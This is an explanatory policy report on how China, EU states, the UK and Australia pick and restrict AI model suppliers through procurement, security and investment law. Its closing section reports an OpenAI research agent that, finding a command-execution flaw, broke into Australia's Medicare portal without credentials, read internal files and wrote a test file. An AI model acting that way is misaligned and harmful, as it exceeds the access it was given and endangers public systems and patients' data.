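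China's other concern is ownership. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion. Manus makes AI agents, and it had started in China before moving its headquarters to Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, and regulators stopped the deal in April, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). Bloomberg instead reports that Beijing made Meta undo the deal. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, adds that officials then moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Moving to Singapore therefore did not prevent Chinese regulators from intervening in the sale of Manus.

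In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss restricting access to China's best models. They also discussed prosecuting people who steal or leak the technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) specifically mentions overseas access. China has announced no such restriction.

### When a domestic supplier leaks the data

Buying from a Chinese company does not guarantee that the data stay in China. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of passing their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge and collecting the answers, which the developers could use to train their own models. Some of the requests contained information about military facilities, according to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026).

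The Information reported that within two weeks China's internet regulator had summoned all seven companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) summarises the figures in Anthropic's report.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
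| Zhipu | 3.4 million | Not given |

The investigation soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, apparently because of the content of the examples Anthropic had published, although Alibaba's traffic was several times larger. According to Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), which relays Western press reports, officials visited both companies' offices, questioned executives, and feared that military, police and corporate data had reached the Americans. Officials had announced no penalty by late September.

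Anthropic has an interest in accusing its rivals, and no one could establish how much sensitive material was involved without the companies' logs. The case still shows a weakness in any rule based on who the supplier is, because a police department that chose DeepSeek's online service for being Chinese could not tell which model was answering.

### What the military asks for

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and three groups of researchers have searched them for the names of models. Jamestown found dozens of documents over about six months of 2025 that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek. The purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred such documents would be about one in 45,000. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters counted a dozen tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and one that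 named Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on thousands of AI-related notices from three years. The House committees added more recent notices, which IANS describes.

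| Date | Model requested | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber range, where staff practise attacks |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modelling of electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
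| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents, with no internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |

The committees also cite a cyber range notice dated 10 July that requires "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice CSET dates to March 2025 contains the same two phrases, so the notices may well belong to one project, and counting them separately could exaggerate demand.

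A public tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether anyone delivered the system or whether it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say their data cannot support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The counts could also be too low, because secret purchases may not appear in public tenders and a unit can download open weights for free without issuing one.

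DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits almost any use, so a PLA contractor can install it on a closed network without asking the company. China's military therefore has no need to argue with DeepSeek over a usage policy, whereas the Pentagon did argue with Anthropic over one. The company that signs the contract is usually an integrator. Jamestown found that private firms won most of the DeepSeek work. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, an earlier CSET study of 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 similarly found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won more than once reported no state ownership.

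The PLA's technology is not purely Chinese either. The laboratory that asked for DeepSeek-70B in May 2025 also wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is the version of R1 built on Meta's Llama. If the laboratory meant that version, it was asking for a model based on an American one, as well as American chips. But many other notices require domestic technology.

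Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek. Jamestown cites papers in which they complain that R1 is too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. Others worry that open publication makes the models easier to manipulate. Foreign governments have raised similar worries about models in general.

### The official case against American models

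Chinese officials make two arguments about American models. One is about Chinese people using them. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay services, grey-market platforms that resell access to foreign models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The following month Beijing called Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code a security back door (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*). A tool that reads a programmer's files and sends parts of them to a server abroad does expose data, even if nobody has hidden anything in it. Other governments have the same well-founded worry about DeepSeek's app. A relay service increases the exposure because one more company sees every prompt.

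The other argument is that foreigners could use American models against China. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made this argument in September in the internet regulator's journal. He put political and ideological security first among six risks, fearing that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours cheaply. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes, however, that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The hacking danger is real, but keeping American models out of Chinese offices would not reduce it.

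The warnings have not kept American models out of Chinese defence research. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found military researchers using answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Training their own systems means the researchers don't depend on an American service, but those systems may still inherit the American models' faults. CrowdStrike's tests on DeepSeek's small Llama-based model suggest that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its biases.

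China has no general AI law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides only in broad terms for supporting AI and supervising its risks more closely. In November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could apply to the models that ministries run internally, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

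## How do the European Union and its member states choose and limit AI suppliers?

Each of the European Union's 27 member states chooses the suppliers for its own army and intelligence services. The EU treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the EU has no power comparable to the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic. But EU law governs the single market, cybersecurity and most public purchasing, and the companies that sell models to armies also sell them to hospitals, tax offices and power companies. A French defence official can therefore choose a model fairly freely, but a French hospital buying the same model must follow several layers of EU rules.

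### What the national security exclusion covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not apply to AI systems that a company sells or a government uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies whether soldiers or a contractor operate the system.

The AI Act excludes systems only when they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and nearly all foundation models are also civilian products. If a developer sells the same document-analysis system to an army and a customs office, the system has to comply with the Act. If the police borrow a system built for the army, the Act covers that use, because its recitals place law enforcement and public security outside the exclusion. The line is hard to draw for a counter-terrorism unit, which may do police work and intelligence work on the same day.

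The AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses refers to AI systems, while the Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer that sells the same model to all its customers has these duties even if its largest customer is an army. A defence ministry that buys the model therefore benefits indirectly from the Act, although the Act does not cover the ministry's own use.

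These duties are the same whoever owns the developer. A Chinese or American company that meets them may sell its model anywhere in the EU, and a government that wants to keep the company out needs another legal basis.

National security is one such basis, but a government can't escape EU law just by invoking it. Austria had hired a company to print its passports without holding a competition, arguing that the work was too sensitive. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria because it had not shown that skipping the competition was necessary. It could have held one and required strict secrecy from the bidders. A ministry should easily meet this test when it buys a model for intelligence analysis, but might not when it buys one to answer letters from the public.

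### Five instruments

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What officials examine | Consequence for a model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In force | The product and the developer's conduct | Duties that apply whatever its nationality |
| Coordinated assessments under the NIS2 directive | In force | Risks in a whole supply chain | None directly; customers must take the results into account |
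| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Proposal | Foreign influence over a supplier | Possible ban from important systems |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposal | Foreign control over a cloud or AI service | Access to sensitive public contracts |
| Cloud sovereignty framework | In use for some of the Commission's own purchases | Much the same, by score | More or fewer points, or rejection |

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important organisations, lets national authorities assess a supply chain together and consider "non-technical" risks, chiefly the risk that a foreign government puts pressure on a supplier. The main precedent is their assessment of 5G phone networks, after which they recommended a set of measures. Most member states passed laws allowing them to restrict high-risk suppliers. But they applied those laws so unevenly that these suppliers still equip many European 5G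 sites, according to the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). In that document, published on 20 January, the Commission proposes replacing recommendations with binding decisions.

### A foreign model supplier under the Cybersecurity Act proposal

The proposal would apply to the 18 critical sectors that NIS2 covers, including energy, transport, health and public administration. It was written mostly with telecoms equipment in mind, but it concerns information technology in general and should apply to AI models, which are software. For example, it should cover a model that a developer outside the EU sells to electricity companies in several member states, which use it to plan repairs and write control software.

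The process would start with a risk assessment, which the Commission or at least three member states could request from the group of national authorities set up under NIS2. The group would have six months to identify the threats and the most important equipment and software. If the Commission saw a significant threat, it could consult the member states and do the assessment itself. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* that a non-technical risk is the likelihood that a foreign state could influence the supplier in a way that disrupts services, compromises products or exposes data. Passing a test for backdoors would therefore not be enough to clear a developer, because the assessment would also consider what its government might make it do later.

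In the Commission's version, officials would then examine whether the developer's home country has laws or practices that make companies tell the state about software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether its courts and democratic institutions can correct abuses, and whether hackers controlled from the country have attacked others. These criteria closely fit China, which since 2021 has required companies to report newly found flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. The Commission could designate the home country a country of concern if it concluded that the risks the country posed were "serious and structural".

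The Commission would also have to decide that the model, or the grid software around it, was a "key ICT asset", meaning technology with an essential and sensitive function. Dependence on a small number of suppliers, a factor relevant to frontier models, would count in favour of that decision. The proposal already lists key assets for telecoms networks, but the Commission would have to adopt a new list for electricity.

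The Commission could then ban electricity companies from using high-risk suppliers in those assets, after studying the cost and whether alternatives exist. It could also choose milder measures, and the effect of several of these would depend on how the model is delivered. A ban on data processing from outside the EU would stop the companies from using the developer's own online service, but not from running a downloaded copy of the model. The Commission could also require independent testing, on-device processing, the removal of remote access, or a second supplier.

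To apply a ban, the Commission would draw up a list of high-risk suppliers by checking where each company is established and who controls it. A developer could comment on the preliminary findings before the Commission listed it. If the developer didn't answer the Commission's questions in time, officials could assume that the designated country controlled it. Listing would also bar the developer from European cybersecurity certificates, work on cybersecurity standards, and public contracts and EU funding that involve key assets.

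The developer could still ask for an exemption. It would have to show "with clear evidence" that its safeguards ruled out undue interference by its home state, and the Commission would have nine months to answer. An open-weight developer might be able to show this for a copy of its model that never contacts the developer, although the home state could have interfered during training. A developer that runs its own online service would find this much harder to show.

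The fines would fall on the developer's customers. For example, an electricity company that kept using the banned model could owe up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, so it would probably remove the model well before the deadline.

This procedure is slower than the American one and considerably fairer to the supplier. Representatives of the member states would vote on the country, the key assets and the ban, though the proposal doesn't require a vote on the list. Anthropic, by contrast, learned of the Pentagon's decisions after Hegseth had signed them. But the European procedure would probably not bind the buyers who worry most about sabotage, because the proposed bans apply to the types of organisation that NIS2 covers. NIS2 excludes public bodies that work in national security and defence, so each member state would still decide for its own army.

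### Dropping the countries

The proposed power to designate countries such as China may be dropped. *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the member states agreed in late November 2026 to remove it because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. Restrictions on suppliers such as Huawei would remain. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that regulators would instead concentrate on individual companies, and that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the decision problematic. The Parliament still has to agree on the final law, so it could try to restore the power.

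Designating countries rather than individual companies matters more for AI than for telecoms, because new model developers appear quickly. Only a handful of companies make 5G equipment, and European officials have known them for decades, whereas few officials had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025. If a country were designated, the Commission would only have to establish where a developer is based or who controls it. Otherwise, it might have to build a case against each company, and its restrictions could have the same gaps as those of the American agencies that have banned DeepSeek but not Qwen or Kimi.

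The Commission's proposal does allow bans on individual companies, which may indicate what the governments have in mind. The Commission could ban a foreign company's products without designating its country if the company posed a significant risk to the economy or society of at least three member states. The recitals require "clear evidence" of this risk, while the article itself requires only "sufficient reason to consider" that it exists, a difference that a supplier would argue about if it challenged a ban in court.

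The company route applies to any non-EU company, including American ones. The United States would not fit the country criteria well, because its courts do overrule the government, as Judge Lin did in August. But an American developer is clearly open to influence by a foreign state, as events in February 2026 showed.

Governments have also tried to relax the proposal's deadline for phone networks, which gave operators at most 36 months to remove risky equipment. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that they want it to depend on the level of risk and the available alternatives.

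### Rules for cloud and AI services

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Member states would assess how sensitive their public services are and assign them to one of four levels of protection from foreign control. According to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Eubelius, the rules concern purchases of AI systems as well as cloud services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the levels, which would probably affect models roughly as follows.

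| Level | Main requirement | An American company's own service | American open weights run by a European cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Possible from a European data centre | Possible |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Doubtful | Probably possible |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staffing criteria | No | Possible, if officials judge the operator and not the model |
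| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | No | Doubtful, since the buyer cannot examine the training |

Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) is too sweeping in claiming that no American provider can legally meet the standards, because the first level depends mainly on where the infrastructure is. The claim is much closer to the truth for the upper levels. The top level, which includes defence, would also be hard for European companies to reach, since they mostly train and run their models on American chips.

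*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Warso (2026) for the think tank Open Future, argues that the proposal is likely to preserve the status quo. The proposal treats dependence on foreign companies as a problem of information security, and one of its legal thresholds refers to "the preservation of public order", which, according to the report, effectively excludes some public activities. A state that classified most of its work as ordinary could keep buying much as it does now. The Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text.

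The Commission already uses a related system, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, for some of its own purchases. The framework grades each bidder on eight objectives, from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty). At level 2, EU law applies and is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain. The Commission rejects any bidder that falls below the required minimum on any objective.

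The remaining bidders receive a score out of 100. The supply chain counts for 20% of it, while strategy and ownership, day-to-day operation, and technology count for 15% each. Exposure to foreign law, control of data and AI, and security count for 10% each, and environmental sustainability for 5%. A supplier with zero for exposure to foreign law and full marks elsewhere would score 90, even though the test is meant to measure sovereignty. The minimum levels prevent this, so the test is much weaker if a buyer sets them low.

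In April 2026 the Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million under this framework to four bidders led by European companies. One winning group included S3NS, which is controlled by the French defence firm Thales and runs Google's cloud software. The purchase was meant to promote sovereignty, but it still allowed American technology under European control.

### France

Among member states, France has gone furthest in choosing a domestic model for its armed forces. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops foundation models and publishes the weights of many of them. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders without fixing how much the buyer will purchase. All branches of the forces can use the agreement, as can some public bodies attached to the ministry, such as the atomic energy commission.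 The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the work, and the models run on French infrastructure.

This arrangement deals well with two of the dangers that worry governments, because the prompts stay in France and no foreign government can easily order Mistral to stop. It protects less well against hidden behaviour, since Mistral also trains on public web text. The ministry announced the agreement but didn't publish its text, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral's usage policy limits what the forces may do.

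Mistral is partly foreign-owned. The largest investor in its 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and American venture funds and Nvidia also own shares. In 2024, the French armed forces ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, together with the French operator Orange, to supply its classified AI supercomputer. France can replace a model supplier more easily than a chip supplier, and in practice it has accepted its dependence on foreign chip suppliers.

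For cloud services, France relies on SecNumCloud, a security standard run by its cybersecurity agency. A qualified provider must have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may own more than 24% of the provider, and non-EU shareholders together may own no more than 39%. Foreign subcontractors may not have access to customers' data. The standard covers the company that hosts the data but contains little about the models running on its servers. A French ministry could in principle run DeepSeek's weights on a SecNumCloud service without breaking the standard, though other security rules might forbid it.

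S3NS obtained this qualification in December 2025. Thales employees operate the service and Google has no access to the data, but the software needs Google's updates. If the US government blocked them, the service would work for a while, then become less secure each month as unpatched flaws accumulated.

### Germany

Germany uses both American and European suppliers. In May 2025 BWI, the company that runs the Bundeswehr's computer systems, signed a contract for Google's cloud software on two installations cut off from the internet. BWI operates them in its own data centres, so Google can't see the data or switch the installations off. Google offers its Gemini models for such isolated systems, which could give the German forces access to an American frontier model. In April 2025 BWI had signed an agreement for openDesk, an open-source office suite from a German state-owned company, as an alternative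 to Microsoft's.

Germany's federal IT centre built KIPITZ, a portal that gives federal civil servants access to language models running in the centre's own data centres. Officials can replace one model with another without rebuilding the portal. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a plan with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to both countries' administrations. Meanwhile, SAP's subsidiary Delos has been preparing to run Microsoft's cloud software for German public bodies.

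German officials seem to care less about where the technology was developed than about who operates it and whether they could replace it. This approach gives them better products than a rule allowing only European technology would, but it leaves them dependent on several American companies for updates.

### The Netherlands

In January 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that Dutch ministries bought more than half of their public cloud services from the American companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also found that nobody had done the required risk assessment for about two-thirds of the most important services. These figures cover cloud services in general, but they matter for AI because an office that already uses Microsoft's software can usually add Microsoft's AI assistant with little effort.

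Dutch members of parliament responded by calling for European alternatives. Later that year, the tax authority still decided to move its office work to Microsoft 365 because it found no European product adequate. The government is also funding a Dutch language model, GPT-NL, which has a budget of €13.5 million. That is enough for a useful research model, but American developers spend many times as much on a single frontier model.

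### Are American suppliers a risk?

France and the Netherlands have argued for years about whether cloud providers should have to be protected from foreign law. When EU officials drafted a security certificate for cloud services, France wanted the certificate's highest level to require this protection, as the French SecNumCloud certificate does. The Netherlands and several other states objected that the requirement would shut out American companies, and officials removed it from the draft in 2024. The EU certificate is still unfinished.

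Those who see a risk in using American suppliers can point to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the data are stored in Europe. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. The director, who was under oath, said that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

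The other concern is that an American supplier could withdraw its service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the court, but sanctions can make it illegal for an American company to serve a European customer, even if the company wants to continue. In January 2026 President Trump also threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. He soon withdrew the threat, but the episode made it harder to argue that the United States would never put economic pressure on an ally.

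The case on the other side is mostly about capability and cost. The European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, reports that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software and that the EU lacks computing capacity. The Commission hopes to triple data centre capacity, but according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) this would take five to seven years. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the new rules could push institutions towards certified providers that "cannot support serious AI workloads". It adds that European cloud companies' share of the market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, despite billions in public spending. (The research firm Synergy later put the share at about 15% and stable, so the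 decline seems to have stopped.)

A weaker model also creates security risks. If an agency avoids American models because of possible harm from the US government, and its own model misses malicious code that an American one would have found, it has exposed itself to a more likely harm from criminals. How much a weaker model matters depends on the task. Mistral's models have generally trailed the leading American ones on difficult reasoning and programming, but a ministry that wants to summarise letters may hardly notice the difference. A ministry can test both on its own work, but few governments have published such comparisons.

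The evidence on cost is thin as well. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 by replacing Microsoft's office programs, after a one-off investment of about €9 million. But office programs are much easier to replace than a frontier model, and the figures come from the government that chose the policy. A state that runs a model in its own data centre also has to pay for expensive chips even when they are idle.

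Another objection concerns trade. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement from the trade association CCIA, Peters (2026) argues that the proposal discriminates against foreign companies. CCIA's members include large American suppliers. According to the parliamentary briefing, most of the critics come from outside the EU, while several European stakeholders support the plan. Both groups have money at stake. The objection has some legal weight because the United States belongs to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which gives American companies the right to bid for many European public contracts. The agreement has a security exception, which would cover an intelligence system more easily than a payroll system.

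The two sides are often arguing about different products. The CLOUD Act and sanctions are serious threats to a service run by an American company, but they can have little effect on an American open-weight model on a disconnected German server. A rule based only on the developer's nationality would treat the two the same. It would also overrate a European developer whose model runs on a foreign company's cloud.

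## How do the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India choose AI suppliers?

These six countries buy most of their frontier models from American companies, as EU members do, but each makes its own rules for choosing and excluding suppliers. Canada, Japan, South Korea and India also spend public money on domestic developers whose models could replace some of the foreign ones. The United Kingdom and Australia have relied more on controlling their suppliers, and the British rules are the most elaborate of the six.

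### British exclusion and debarment

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, lets a British public body exclude a supplier from a competition, or end its contract, if the supplier threatens national security. A minister can also add a supplier to a public debarment list that buyers must check. Depending on the entry, buyers either must exclude the supplier from a certain type of contract, such as technology for sensitive government sites, or can decide for themselves whether to exclude it.

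If a supplier isn't on the list, the buyer has to assess it. The UK government's *Guidance* (2025) tells buyers to check first whether the purchase is sensitive enough to justify the effort. The buyer then considers whether the supplier could pose a threat, notifies the supplier, and reads its reply before deciding whether it does. If it does, the buyer must still ask whether contract terms could reduce the risk enough. A local council also needs a minister's agreement, which takes about two months. Government departments can decide for themselves after consulting the National Security Unit for Procurement, a small team in the Cabinet Office.

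The Act deliberately leaves "national security" undefined. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Security Debarment Protocol Summary* (2026), officials consider whether a foreign state could control or compel the supplier, whether its product has exploitable weaknesses, and how sensitive the customer's systems and data are. A Chinese developer with an online service would do badly on the first criterion and probably on the second. An American developer is harder to assess, because Washington could order it to stop supplying Britain. But the guidance mainly covers states known to threaten the UK, so the British rules deal better with sabotage by a rival than with an ally cutting off supply.

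A British minister would have found it easier than Hegseth did to fit Anthropic's conduct into the law, because the Procurement Act 2023 contains no list of acts such as sabotage or manipulation. But the procedure would have been much harder to satisfy. Before deciding, the minister must tell the supplier about the debarment investigation and share as much of the reasoning as security allows. The supplier can also offer to change its staffing or governance to remove the threat. Announcing the result on social media before anyone had written the risk assessment would be difficult to defend in a British court. However, the court could hear secret evidence without the supplier present, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance*.

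The regime also has gaps. The exclusion rules don't apply to contracts below a certain value, so an office that accepts a nearly free chatbot, like the one Anthropic offered American agencies for a dollar, may never have to assess the developer. Buyers must check intended subcontractors, but a developer may not count as a subcontractor if the contractor has only downloaded its open weights. The most secret purchases can be exempt from the Act, in which case buyers have no duty under it to hold a competition or exclude suppliers.

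There is no public sign that ministers have debarred a model supplier. The debarment list was empty in mid-2025. In *Contracts*, a ministerial answer to Parliament about Chinese companies, Jarvis (2025) declined to discuss investigations but promised that any debarred supplier would appear on the list. The Cabinet Office unit's page, last updated in June 2026, still stated that the list would stay blank until a minister added a supplier.

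Ministers have since encouraged departments to use the exemption more. On 19 June, HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* (2026) announced guidance for applying it in important sectors. Civil Service World's *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security* (2026) reports that these include AI. A department could use the exemption to choose a British supplier without an ordinary competition. But the Treasury added that close allies will often have suitable suppliers, so the guidance doesn't rule out American models.

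### Secret orders and foreign developers

The Procurement Act covers purchases by public bodies and some utilities. To reach private companies that run essential services, the government is relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026.

In August UK ministers proposed a power to order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove products already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) explains that the power follows the 2021 law used to remove Huawei from British 5G networks, but is less open. Ministers would normally have to publish the name of the company that received an order, but not the name of the supplier. They would have no duty to send the supplier a copy of the order, and could cite security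 grounds for not consulting it.

An electricity company could therefore be ordered to remove a model, and the model's developer could learn of the order only when the company cancelled its contract. Secrecy makes sense when an explanation would reveal an intelligence source, but it also makes factual mistakes harder to correct, such as the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's remote access to Claude.

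A second amendment, tabled on 19 October, concerns AI developers directly. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving broad discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refuse. Smith, who criticises the clause, explains that the Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier just because an energy company or data centre uses its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim more narrowly, as understanding AI security incidents and stopping them from recurring. The amendment's reach will depend on secondary legislation, on which the government has promised to consult industry.

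Smith worries most that developers will respond by releasing models late in Britain or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The British figure is low, and some of those delays may have had commercial causes. But even a short delay at the wrong time would matter to a country that depends on foreign models to find software flaws.

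### Investment screening

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company's shares or votes must get approval first if the company works in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The AI category currently covers technology for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, and for cyber security. Ministers can also examine deals outside the 17 areas, and they can block a deal or attach conditions. They clear most deals within 30 working days.

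Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI developer, in 2014, before the Act existed. A similar purchase today would very probably need approval. The Act does not apply when a ministry subscribes to ChatGPT, because the ministry is buying a service, not control of a company.

Lawyers and businesses complained that the AI category covered too many harmless deals. Ministers agreed in March to focus it on companies that create or modify AI systems and to drop most of those that only use them, according to the UK government's response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). A retailer with a licensed chatbot would no longer count as an AI company. Ministers also plan to clarify the category for critical suppliers to government, which would include companies that provide certain data services to the 24 ministerial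 departments. The old definitions apply until new regulations replace them, according to Gowling WLG's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms*.

### What the British memoranda bind anyone to

In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with four model suppliers.

| Supplier | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Claude in public services; research on AI security and the economy |
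| Cohere | June 2025 | AI in public services and national security; a larger London office |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible uses in justice, defence and education; data centres; sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | An automated science laboratory; access to scientific models; education; safety research |

The memoranda are statements of intent and are not legally binding. They don't commit the government to buying a model, or the suppliers to continuing to provide one, charging a certain price, or accepting particular military uses. If OpenAI left Britain, its memorandum would give ministers no claim against the company.

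The enforceable duties are in separate contracts. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged to give ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for jobseekers on the government's website. The Ministry of Defence had already given Google Cloud a £400 million contract for an isolated cloud. A memorandum probably helps a supplier win such work, because the supplier's staff get to know officials and their problems before a competition opens, but it doesn't replace the competition.

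The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also involve the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. Narayan told Parliament in October that officials had spent weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government would not have needed those talks if it had a legal right to the models, and the October amendment may be an attempt to acquire that right.

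Britain increasingly needs access to frontier AI because it uses the technology to protect its own systems. Two pilot programmes found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. He didn't give the severity of the flaws or name the models. The government has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies, but Britain has no independently owned developer of frontier models that the government could buy from.

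### Australia's ownership and hosting rules

Australian departments have to follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, under which the head of the Home Affairs department can issue binding directions. A direction of July 2024 requires them to look for foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy and maintain technology, and to manage the risks they find. A department has to consider whether another state could use the supplier against Australia, but it can still buy from a foreign supplier if it can control the risk. Home Affairs later used the same power to issue directions against DeepSeek and Kaspersky.

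Australia has a separate Hosting Certification Framework for the data centres and cloud services that hold sensitive government information. Providers at the higher of its two levels, "strategic", let the government set conditions on their ownership and control. Those at the lower level, "assured", accept safeguards against a change of owner or other events that could expose the data. American cloud companies have qualified. In 2024 Australia also agreed to spend at least A$2 billion on a top secret cloud that Amazon is building for its defence and intelligence agencies.

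Both sets of rules deal mainly with who owns the supplier and where the data are. A Claude or GPT model running on a certified cloud in Sydney can pass, although nobody in Australia has examined its training. Neither set of rules was designed for an AI company that reaches a government system without being its supplier, as happened in June 2026.

### The Medicare breach

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics through an online portal. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

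Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, confirms that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, taken login details or deleted anything.

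OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but waited another four weeks to tell Australia. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message until a routine check the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

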